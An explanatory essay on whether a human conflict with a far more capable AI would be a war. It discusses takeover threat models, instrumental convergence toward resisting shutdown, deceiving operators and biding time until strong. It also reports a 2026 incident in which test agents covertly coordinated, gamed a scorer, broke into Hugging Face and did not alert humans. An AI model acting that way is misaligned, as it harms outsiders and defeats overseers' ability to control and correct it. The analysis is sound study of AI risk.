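# Would a conflict between humans and a far more capable AI be a war?

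## What would make a conflict with an AI a war?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, hold lasting control over what happens in the world. Writers have imagined one for more than a century, usually as a war. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that brought the word "robot" into science fiction, artificial servants revolt and kill most of humanity. *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii*, a September 2026 article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about experts' fears of extinction, opens with the example of the film *Terminator 2* (1991). The film begins in a ruined world in 2029, where Skynet, a military AI that has escaped human control, commands robots and flying machines that hunt the last people still fighting for survival. The fighting goes on for years, and the humans have a chance.

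Many researchers who take the danger seriously think an AI's attempt at takeover would succeed or fail quickly rather than become a war. They expect the AI to harm people while pursuing some other aim, without malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without disliking ants. A capable AI would also have little use for an army of humanoid robots if a pathogen could do the same work more efficiently. A contest that one side wins before the other notices it would make a poor plot, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), says that fiction has a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make good ones.

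This expectation rests on a belief about the gap in ability. Four speakers hold it in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning of people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. They argue that AI will quickly pass human-level intelligence, that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and that humans therefore could not control such an AI, negotiate with it or contest what it did. Other writers decline to describe the fight. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who hold that an escaped superintelligence would almost certainly end civilisation also consider it impossible to say precisely how. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens speculation about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But someone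 who cannot say how a takeover would go has only weak grounds for saying that it would be short.

Some people reject the premise. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls machines that rise up and wipe out humanity a science-fiction trope, unsupported by any realistic understanding of the technology. This is an objection to the scenario's likelihood, and it leaves open whether such an event should be called a war.

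A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and research. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, describes one in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* as a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. Either kind would be misaligned if its goals differed from those its makers or humanity wanted it to have. The dispute about war concerns what a conflict with a misaligned superintelligence would be like if one existed. CBS News reports that superintelligence remains hypothetical, although AI agents can already work together without supervision, and an AI model that OpenAI was testing recently hacked another company, Hugging Face.

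### What scholars mean by war

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832), defined war as an act of violence "intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". He described it as a duel on a larger scale, and compared it to two wrestlers, each using physical force to make the other submit. He added a condition that matters a good deal for AI, which is that war is a collision of two living forces, never the action of a living force on a lifeless mass. If one side put up no resistance, there would be no war. While both wrestlers are standing, neither controls the match, because each has to respond to the other.

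Clausewitz's word "living" should not by itself rule out a machine. He was contrasting things that push back with things that do not, and a superintelligence would push back. Humans might be unable to, which would make them the lifeless mass.

Political scientists needed a definition of war that they could use to count wars. J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who began the Correlates of War project, a dataset of wars from 1816 onwards, took the loss of human life to be war's dominant characteristic. Meredith Reid Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* gives the rule they settled on, which requires sustained combat between organised armed forces, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. In *Resort to Arms* (1982), Small and Singer explicitly added that the forces on both sides must be capable of "effective resistance". Sarkees's *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (2023) explains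 that they used this condition to separate wars from massacres, one-sided killing by states and riots. The condition also covers weaker opponents, and the Correlates of War Project's *Extra StateWars Codebook* (2023) applies it to the non-state forces that fight a state from outside its borders.

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden run another long-standing count, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). They record an armed conflict once fighting between a government and an organised opponent kills 25 people in a year, and a war once it kills 1,000. The two sides must also have a stated incompatibility, meaning that they have declared, in speech or writing, positions on government or territory that cannot both prevail. When a government or an organised group deliberately kills civilians, the researchers count those deaths separately, as one-sided violence.

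Neither project designed its rules with machines in mind, and reading them literally produces some silly results. For example, UCDP treats a non-state group as formally organised only if it has announced a name. The broadest definition, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein wrote for AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, avoids this problem. Under his definition, a war is any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. It doesn't require a state, an army or a minimum number of deaths. The AI side could be a swarm of identical agents, a corporation or government of different AIs, or one superintelligent agent acting alone.

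That last example is odd, because Goldstein has by then set aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. His paper is about AGI with a human level of power, and why it and humanity might fail to reach a bargain. He says that strategic models of conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, since the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. This limits his models but not his definition, which could still cover a conflict with a superintelligence that his account of the causes of war could not explain.

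### Five tests

These accounts overlap enough to give five tests of whether a conflict is a war: the parties act with purpose, they are aware of each other, the violence is large-scale, they keep responding to each other's moves, and each side can hurt the other.

All of these definitions require the parties to have purposes. Clausewitz compares war to wrestling, where each man tries to make the other submit, and Goldstein's wars have a goal. Small and Singer looked for organised forces, and UCDP concentrates on planned political campaigns and leaves out spontaneous violence. People disagree about whether an AI could have purposes in the relevant sense, though few would dispute the requirement itself.

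Mutual awareness has less support as a requirement, and no definition states it outright. It follows from Clausewitz's comparison of war to a wrestling match, since someone who does not know he is in a match is hardly wrestling. The Uppsala rules come close to requiring it because they call for a stated incompatibility, and a party that states its aims tells its opponent that there is a dispute. A superintelligence that hid its aims until it had won would not have stated any incompatibility. Goldstein's wording would not exclude that case, although the AIs he has in mind reason strategically, by which he means that they anticipate other agents' decisions and plan around them. It is disputed whether awareness on one side is enough.

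Everyone agrees in principle that war involves large-scale violence, but definitions differ on whose deaths count. The Correlates of War threshold counts armed personnel who die in combat, or later from wounds or disease contracted in the war theatre, and excludes civilians. UCDP includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. Such rules can determine whether an unequal conflict is recorded at all. Small and Singer at first counted only the state's own losses in colonial wars, because there were no reliable figures for the other side, so a campaign in which an empire killed thousands and lost a few hundred men did not qualify. Sarkees reports that the number of recorded colonial wars rose significantly when their successors began counting the dead on both sides. An AI would presumably have no personnel to lose, and its victims could be mostly civilians, whose deaths would not count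 toward the Correlates of War threshold even if a million of them were killed.

Whether a conflict is a war also depends on the means used. The Uppsala researchers define "arms" as any material means, from bombs to sticks and water, and exclude psychological power. By this definition, an AI that took over by persuasion alone would not have used armed force, however bad the result.

Clausewitz describes war as action and reaction, the Correlates of War rule requires sustained combat, and Goldstein's definition also includes the word "sustained". Singer and Small held that sustained combat could be lengthy or brief, and Sarkees glosses it as mutual military action. Her list includes a war between India and the state of Hyderabad that lasted from 13 to 17 September 1948. An AI takeover as fast as researchers expect could therefore still be a war, but only if humans fought back.

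The accounts differ most over whether each side must be able to hurt the other. Clausewitz's remark about non-resistance and the condition of effective resistance both support this requirement, while Goldstein's definition leaves it out. Even its supporters do not require roughly equal losses. The Correlates of War coders identify the main combatant by the deaths it causes, and Sarkees points out that this lets them count a state that kills with bombs or missiles, and loses hardly anyone, as a major participant. It is harder to say how weak resistance can become before it stops being effective, and a conflict with a superintelligence would raise exactly that question.

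Three ordinary cases show how the tests come apart.

| Test | War between two states | Massacre of people who cannot resist | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful parties | Yes | Yes, but only one side is organised to fight | Humans only |
| Mutual awareness | Yes | Usually | Humans only |
| Large-scale violence | Yes | Yes | Mass death without violence |
| Sustained exchange of moves | Yes | No | In appearance |
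| Each side can hurt the other | Yes | No | In a loose sense |

The war between Russia and Ukraine passes every test. It was the deadliest conflict of 2025, with at least 94,700 deaths, about 62 per cent of the world's battle-related total, according to a 2026 press release from Uppsala University's UCDP. The same release cites reports of extensive massacres of civilians in Sudan after a paramilitary alliance took the city of El Fasher, in the Darfur region. These massacres are the main reason deaths from one-sided violence worldwide reached about 76,500 in 2025, the highest figure since 1994. The killers had a purpose and killed on a huge scale, but the victims had no means of fighting back, so this was a massacre and not a war. Sudan was also at war at the time, and researchers distinguish the two kinds of violence by who is killing whom.

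A pandemic can kill more people than either, and politicians often speak of being at war with a virus. Singer and Small allowed for war without violence only as a metaphor, and the politicians' phrase is such a metaphor. A virus has no goals and no knowledge of its hosts. The last two rows of the table are less clear-cut. People develop vaccines, and new variants spread that evade them. This looks like move and countermove, though the virus changes through selection, without any plan. Humans can also "hurt" a virus, and even eradicate it. Someone who looked only at the pattern of attacks and losses might mistake a long pandemic for a war, which is a reason to keep the requirement that both sides act with purpose.

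An engineered pathogen, which some writers think an AI would prefer to robots as a weapon, is hard to classify. If a superintelligence released one in secret, there would be a purposeful attacker and an enormous number of deaths, as in a massacre, but the victims would experience it as a pandemic and might die without learning that they had an enemy. In 2023 a group of prominent figures signed a statement, which Goldstein quotes, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison concerns how bad the outcome might be and doesn't indicate whether an AI catastrophe would resemble a war or a pandemic.

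### Conflict, violence and war

People who talk about a war with AI tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether humans and the AI would have conflicting interests. They would if the AI were misaligned and wanted resources or freedom of action that humans also wanted, or that humans wanted to deny it. *Why They Disagree* records a version of this reasoning from twelve speakers, three times as many as argued from the gap in intelligence, so it seems to be the more common reason for worry among the pessimists.

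A conflict of interests between humans and an AI might not turn violent. States often have clashing interests but rarely fight over them, and Goldstein complains that writers on AI safety have overlooked the fact that "most conflicts do not end in war". Fighting destroys things that both sides value, which gives each a reason to settle. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues against what it describes as the conventional view, that a superintelligence would simply take what it wanted. That view needs a separate argument, because misalignment alone doesn't imply violence. An AI might get its way by trade, by fraud, or by making itself so useful that people handed over control, so a takeover could happen without violence.

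It makes sense to ask whether the violence would be a war only if the answer to both questions is yes. Whether it would be a war matters for what humans could do about their situation, though it would not change the number of dead. Threats, truces and negotiated surrenders all depend on an opponent who knows the other side is there and stands to lose something by fighting on.

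## Does the AI have to be an agent that knows it has an opponent?

For the argument about war, the AI only has to be an agent in the thin sense that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). This requires much less than consciousness, although people sometimes say that a machine cannot be an enemy because it is not conscious and so cannot want anything.

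Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from the laws of physics, or from what someone designed the thing to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as having beliefs and goals and asking what it would be sensible for it to do next. Someone playing a chess computer can't work out the voltages in its chips and probably doesn't know its code, but can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett thought that having goals amounts to no more than being reliably predictable in this way. Someone who disagrees can say that the computer only behaves as if it wanted to win, but the disagreement doesn't affect the argument about war, because the human player loses either way.

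The stance is easy to overuse. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions a driver who says that his car didn't want to start. Talk of wanting adds nothing in this case, since a mechanic who checks the battery will make better predictions. It becomes useful when the usual route to a result is blocked. An agent then looks for another way to get what it wanted, whereas a thermostat stops working if someone cuts its wire.

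Goldstein asks for more than this. The AIs in his paper can reason strategically, which he breaks down into planning, theory of mind, situational awareness and deception. Each would help an AI in a contest with operators who are considering whether to shut it down. Planning would let it put its steps in order and leave anything alarming until last. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, would let it predict which signs would alarm the operators and which they would put down to a fault. Situational awareness is an AI's knowledge of what it is, what it can do and its circumstances, and does not imply consciousness. An AI without it might plan brilliantly inside a game but never register that it was a program that could be switched off, so it would have no reason to see the operators as a danger. Deception would let it keep the operators from learning that there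 was a contest.

A party can fight a war without deceiving anyone, and armies have often invaded openly. The other three abilities are harder to do without. Goldstein thinks that AI systems already have many of them, and cites a 2024 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed humans on most tests of theory of mind. These tests mostly involve working out what a character in a short story believes or means, so they are weaker evidence about how a model would cope with someone trying to outwit it.

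The agent can also be a group of programs. Goldstein considers the objection that AIs would need a government to coordinate them in a war. He replies that they might form one gradually, beginning with strikes at the companies that employ them and ending with taxes and police forces. They could also manage without one, as guerrillas do in civil wars, because even loosely coordinated groups can disrupt a state. Dennett's account also applies to a swarm of programs. If the best way to predict the swarm is to ascribe one goal to all of it, the swarm can be a party to the conflict.

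### Why an AI might oppose people it does not hate

Films tend to give hostile machines human motives. Bostrom borrows an illustration of this mistake from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, who noticed that old science-fiction magazines often showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably gave the insect human desires without considering whether it would have them. An alien would have evolved, so it might share our interest in food or our fear of injury, but an AI need not care about either.

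Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals a real AI would have. Goldstein points out that developers can't give an AI a goal directly, because it acquires its goals through training. They may reward the wrong thing, or the AI may learn a goal that produces the behavior they want during training but different behavior after release.

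The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a harmless goal does not make an AI safe, because advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek resources, power and its own continued operation.

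The sand-counter, for example, needs years to finish its count, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It is also more likely to finish if its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. More computers and energy would speed up the count, so it has a reason to acquire them. But people own the computers and energy, and they can shut the AI down or retrain it. The AI therefore has several reasons to work against people, even though its only aim is to finish the count.

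Bostrom claims only that certain intermediate aims would help an agent with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the AI has to struggle against. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, without feeling any drive to do it.

Reasons of this kind also depend on the agent's chances of success. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the sand-counter has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its count if it keeps running. If it accepts shutdown, there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will complete the count some other way. If it resists and fails, they will abandon the project. It then has reason to resist only if its chance of success is better than one in nine. An AI with this goal would therefore submit while it was weak and resist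 once it was strong, so its good behaviour early on would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two exceptions, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals. The second may matter in a conflict. Software can copy itself, and Bostrom observes that such an agent might care more about whether its goal survives than whether any particular copy does. Threatening to destroy one copy might then achieve very little.

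An AI with all these reasons to work against people might still have other reasons to spare them.

### Can indifference lead to war?

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

This differs from Hawking's point about the flooded anthill, though people often treat the two as the same. The ants die because of a project that would have gone ahead unchanged if they had lived somewhere else. An AI that wanted people's atoms would kill them to get something they had, much as a conqueror kills people to get their land. Neither case involves hatred, but war does not require it. A gunner who feels nothing about the people he is shelling is still fighting a war. Clausewitz distinguished hostile feelings from hostile intentions, and based his definition of war on intentions because he found them in every war.

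Harm that really is a side effect is harder to classify. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, but no government treated it as a Soviet attack. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. China doubted this, and the two governments argued largely about intent, which suggests both thought a deliberate strike would have been much graver.

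A superintelligence would rarely be unaware of the harm its actions would do to people. Suppose it covered the world's farmland with solar panels, knowing that people would starve. Its plan would work just as well if they found something else to eat. Calling this an act of war would be a stretch, because the AI would not be using force to make anyone submit. Now suppose people cut the power lines and the AI killed them to keep the electricity flowing. Those deaths would serve its plan, and if the people could keep up their resistance, the conflict would look much more like a war. Clausewitz remarked that a conqueror is always a lover of peace, since he would prefer to enter our country unopposed, and an indifferent AI would be this kind of conqueror.

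Yudkowsky's remark is about indifference to people's welfare, but an AI that cared nothing for their welfare could still take a close interest in what they did. A driver who runs over a beetle has not thought about beetles. A rat-catcher cares no more for rats, but he anticipates their resistance and plans around it. Because rats are wary of unfamiliar food, he may leave out harmless bait for a few days before he adds the poison.

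If an AI ignored people the way the driver ignores beetles, humans might do it real damage before it noticed them. An AI that resembled the rat-catcher might counter their best move before they tried it. A superintelligence would seem to have little reason to ignore people unless it were already so strong that nothing they did could affect it. Until then, human interference would be one of the more obvious threats to its plans.

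### The hurricane objection

A commenter on the online post introducing Goldstein's paper objected that the whole argument assumes humans could negotiate with the AI. The commenter had always pictured an AI catastrophe as a disaster like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The commenter allowed that the AI might instead be a vastly more capable rival, but thought that humans would then be like ants facing humans, and that working out how to negotiate would be a small part of their problem.

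The usual reply is that a hurricane, unlike an agent, does not anticipate countermeasures. A city can publish the height of its sea wall without changing what the next storm does, but if it publishes its plan for shutting down a dangerous AI, the AI can prepare for it. People facing an agent therefore need secrecy as well as good forecasts and strong defenses, and they have to ask whether an apparent lull is part of its plan.

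The commenter is right, though, that humans would have no more bargaining power over the AI than over the weather if they had no way to hurt it and nothing it wanted. But that would be because humans were weak, and the AI would still be an agent. Some human enemies have also left their opponents with almost nothing to negotiate about. In 149 BC Rome ordered the people of Carthage to abandon their city and settle inland. The Carthaginians refused and held out for about three years before the Romans destroyed the city, and historians call this the Third Punic War.

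### Can there be a war that one side does not know about?

A capable AI would know about humans, but humans might not know its plans. Surprise attacks show that one side can begin a war while the other is still unaware of it. The Japanese fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed on 26 November 1941, eleven days before the attack. Japan already had a purpose and a plan, but American sailors in Hawaii did not know the fleet was coming. Still, people date the war between the two countries from 7 December, when the bombs fell and the Americans fired back.

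Many covert operations hide who is fighting but not the fighting itself, so they are poor examples of wars that one side doesn't know about. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. The Americans they shot at knew they were in a war, and American commanders had a good idea of who was flying the planes.

The Stuxnet computer worm comes closer. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before security researchers identified it in 2010, and for some time the plant's engineers seem to have been looking for ordinary faults. Journalists and researchers have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel. Few people call the episode a war by itself, but this may be because the worm is not known to have killed anyone. The case therefore doesn't settle whether the engineers' ignorance of the attack would be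 enough to disqualify it as a war.

The best reading of these cases is that a war can have a first phase that only one side knows about. Defenders who survive and respond can say later that the war had begun before they noticed. But an AI that killed everyone with a secretly released pathogen would have committed a massacre rather than fought a war, because everyone would have died before they could respond. In an intermediate case, people might know they were under attack and fight back without knowing what was attacking them.

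### The Hugging Face incident

Something like that happened on a small scale in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The closest study of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

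The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Some tasks appear to have been impossible, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents were not supposed to be in contact, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to join the attack.

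METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored, so that they could trick the automated scorer into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60, the scorer seemed to be the main motive. An AI classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents had nothing against Hugging Face and broke in because they thought it might hold something useful.

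METR found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Most carried on, and one reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it anyway. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Before this evidence came out, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The evidence fits better with a Hugging Face employee's comment to the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

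The agents showed several of the abilities on Goldstein's list. They divided up the work and made rules for putting an action on hold or vetoing it, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something, a little like the self-sacrificing AI in the LessWrong Wiki's example. They also planned with an opponent in mind, but it was mostly the scorer. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and only rarely about deceiving people. They also spent days preparing for the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

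People at both companies were slow to see what was happening. OpenAI reports that its staff noticed odd activity on 27 June, linked it to the test and let the test continue. They found a more serious compromise on 5 July and took the affected system offline, but testing resumed two days later. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

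The incident was not a war, since there was no violence, but it shows that hundreds of AI agents can cooperate to harm an outsider without any hostility towards it. Until recently that was mostly a theoretical claim. The incident is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. METR's remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the investigators could not run new tests on the model behind most of the activity. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the two models involved, and they warn that it may have given too charitable a picture of the agents. The agents' lack of interest in deceiving people is not very reassuring, because they were trying to fool a marking program. A far more capable system that saw humans as the main obstacle would have more reason to deceive people and would probably be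 better at it.

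## Is a conflict still a war when one side is far stronger?

Even if an AI had goals, planned around its opponents and knew whom it was fighting, there might be no war, because humans might be too weak to fight back. Goldstein sets such cases aside. He also sets aside AIs much weaker than humans, which he thinks would pose little risk.

He bases the upper limit on the stronger side's expected losses. As the gap in power widens, these losses fall towards zero, so that side has less and less reason to threaten, negotiate or hold back. It can simply decide what to do, as a farmer decides whether to clear a field.

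But the stronger side would lose nothing only if its advantage were unlimited, and no real AI's would be. An AI moderately stronger than the world's armies might still lose most of its hardware in a fight. A greater advantage also reduces losses only for the stronger side. The weaker side could still lose everything, so it would have every reason to resist, and the violence could be enormous. To conclude that such a conflict would not be a war, we also need to believe that war by its nature puts both sides at risk.

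### Must both sides be at risk?

The American legal scholar Paul Kahn comes close to this view in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). He had in mind campaigns like NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, in which enemy fire killed no NATO airmen. Kahn asks why soldiers may kill each other when most of them have done nothing wrong. He answers that each threatens the other, so each may kill in self-defence. If only one side is in danger, the safe side loses that justification. Like the police, it may then use force only against people who are guilty of something. Kahn concludes that warfare without mutual risk must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

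In *A Theory of the Drone* (published in French in 2013), the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou contrasts drone strikes with Clausewitz's picture of war as a duel. A drone crew in Nevada might follow a man in Yemen for days, and he can't shoot back, so his best hope is that they lose him. Chamayou calls this a manhunt, in which the hunter seeks an encounter and the prey succeeds by avoiding one, whereas in a duel both sides come to fight.

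Kahn's argument is about when killing is permissible, so it doesn't settle what we should call the killing. It also wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care whether killing was permissible. Chamayou's distinction is more useful here because it concerns what the two sides do. If people spent the conflict hiding from the AI, "hunt" would describe it better than "war". However, drone strikes have often been part of a larger conflict in which the same enemy was shooting at soldiers on the ground. They show that part of a war can be riskless for one side, but not that a whole war can be.

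An obvious objection to both writers is that people call very one-sided colonial campaigns wars. At Omdurman in Sudan in September 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese in a few hours and lost about 50 men. In 1896, the Royal Navy bombarded the sultan's palace in Zanzibar for about 40 minutes, killing or wounding some 500 people on the sultan's side. Only one British sailor was wounded, and historians call this the Anglo-Zanzibar War.

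Such names are not very reliable evidence, because the winners often chose them. The US Army called its killing of Lakota people at Wounded Knee in 1890 a battle, but most historians now call it a massacre. Many lopsided colonial wars were also less lopsided earlier on. Sudanese forces had destroyed an Egyptian army in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) recounts how about 25,000 Zulu warriors, mostly armed with spears and cowhide shields, defeated 1,800 British and colonial troops with modern rifles at Isandlwana in January 1879. The Zulus lost several thousand men in the battle, and Britain won the war within six months. Both the Sudanese and the Zulus could hurt the empire, so neither case shows that a war can exist without mutual risk. Zanzibar is better evidence, but people mostly mention it as a curiosity.

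For civil wars, Small and Singer counted resistance as effective if both sides were organised and ready to fight from the start, or if an unprepared side killed at least 5 per cent as many people as it lost. The Sudanese at Omdurman killed fewer than 1 per cent as many as they lost, but a similar rule would still count their resistance because they came organised for battle. People whom an AI took by surprise would have to meet the 5 per cent threshold, and they could hardly do so against an opponent with no lives to lose. We could count wrecked data centres instead, but it isn't clear how many should equal one death.

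### How fast do the stronger side's losses fall?

Goldstein doesn't say how quickly the stronger side's costs would shrink. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer and car maker, published a simple model of combat in 1914 that gives some idea. Let S be the number of units on the stronger side and W the number on the weaker side. Each strong unit destroys weak units at a rate a, and each weak unit destroys strong units at a rate b. Then:

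dS/dt = −bW

dW/dt = −aS

If each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it, then aS² − bW² stays constant throughout the battle, where S and W are the two sides' numbers and a and b are their effectiveness per unit. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

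Suppose 1,000 strong units face 10,000 weak ones. Having ten times the numbers makes up for a hundredfold disadvantage in effectiveness, so the larger side wins if each strong unit is less than 100 times as effective as a weak one. If each is 400 times as effective, the stronger side has a fighting strength of 400 × 1,000², or 400 million, against 100 million. Dividing the difference by 400 and taking the square root gives 866 survivors, so the stronger side destroys its enemy and loses 134 units, or about 13 per cent. If each is 10,000 times as effective, the stronger side loses only about 5 units, or 0.5 per cent.

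The fight also gets shorter. It lasts (1/√(ab)) × artanh(√(b/a) × W₀/S₀), where W₀ and S₀ are the starting numbers and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. If b stays the same and a rises from 400 times b to 10,000 times b, the fight lasts about 1/27 as long.

So Goldstein is right that the stronger side's losses fall quickly towards zero, but they fall smoothly, and the equations contain no threshold at which a battle becomes something else. With these starting numbers, the stronger side would lose less than one unit once its units were more than about 50,000 times as effective as its opponent's. We could say war ends there, but the cut-off would change if the armies were larger.

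Most of Lanchester's assumptions would fail for an AI. He gave each side a fixed stock of units, but software can copy itself, and an AI that lost a data centre might carry on from a backup. He also held effectiveness constant, whereas an AI might improve its weapons during the conflict. His model has both sides start firing at the same moment and assumes that both can see their targets. In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman dropped the assumption that both sides can see their targets to describe guerrilla war, in which guerrillas aim at soldiers in the open and the soldiers fire blindly at wherever the guerrillas might be. An AI with copies on computers that nobody could identify would have the guerrillas' advantage in addition to its others. The equations also leave out factors that might help humans, such as the AI still needing people to run its power stations, or a second AI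 taking the human side.

### What the analogies assume

Most writers who think the gap would be extreme argue by analogy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 under fire from a modern military. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out their reasons. A superintelligence might find strategies in areas of science that people don't yet understand. It might think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in a chip work far faster than neurons. It could also remember more and copy itself in minutes.

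These are reasons to expect an AI to think better, but a modern military would defeat a regiment of 1825 with equipment that people have already built. Its tanks and aircraft depend on factories, fuel, trained crews and two centuries of industry. The analogy assumes that the AI has already turned its ideas into equipment, or can do so before anyone stops it. Kraus doubts that this would be easy, particularly for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. He adds that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of capable AI agents, some of which might help defend people.

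Even without allies, the cavalry would be in a battle, because the riders would know that someone was shooting at them and they could charge. If we take the comparison literally, it describes a short and hopeless war.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, compares a superintelligence to the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. A novice can predict that Carlsen will win without being able to predict his moves, since anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as he does. The comparison is a response to people who refuse to worry about an AI takeover until someone explains exactly how it would happen.

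AISafety.info acknowledges that the argument works only where there are enough possible strategies for a better player to find surprising ones. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. The real world is complicated enough to meet this condition. But chess also gives both players the same pieces, whereas humans would begin a conflict with nearly all of the world's factories, weapons and land. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against Komodo, a program much stronger than any human, when it started each game without a knight. Developers have since trained programs specially for handicap games, and these do far better against strong players, so an advantage in pieces offers only limited protection.

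A novice who is certain to lose a chess game is still playing chess. Both players know there is a game, they take turns, and the novice may capture a few pieces before losing. So even if humans would certainly lose to a superintelligence, the conflict could still be a war.

The comparison with ants comes closer to showing that a very one-sided conflict isn't a war. When builders pour concrete over a nest, the ants don't know what a building is, can't find the builders' weak points and have no way to object. Humans differ from ants in all three respects. We would have made the AI, might understand roughly what it was doing, and could talk to it. The comparison works only if the AI's lead would make these differences irrelevant. That may be true of some possible AI, but it's what the comparison is supposed to show.

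Ants have also held out against people. In 1957 the US Department of Agriculture began trying to eradicate the imported fire ant from the American South, and over the next two decades aircraft spread insecticide over millions of acres. The ants extended their range anyway. The biologist E. O. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology". The ants had no strategy, but survived because they were numerous and bred quickly. Humans breed slowly, so we can't take much comfort from this, but it shows that a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't necessarily make the weaker side easy to eliminate.

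### The conquistadors

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century involved a much smaller gap between the two sides. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three of them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years he had overthrown an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

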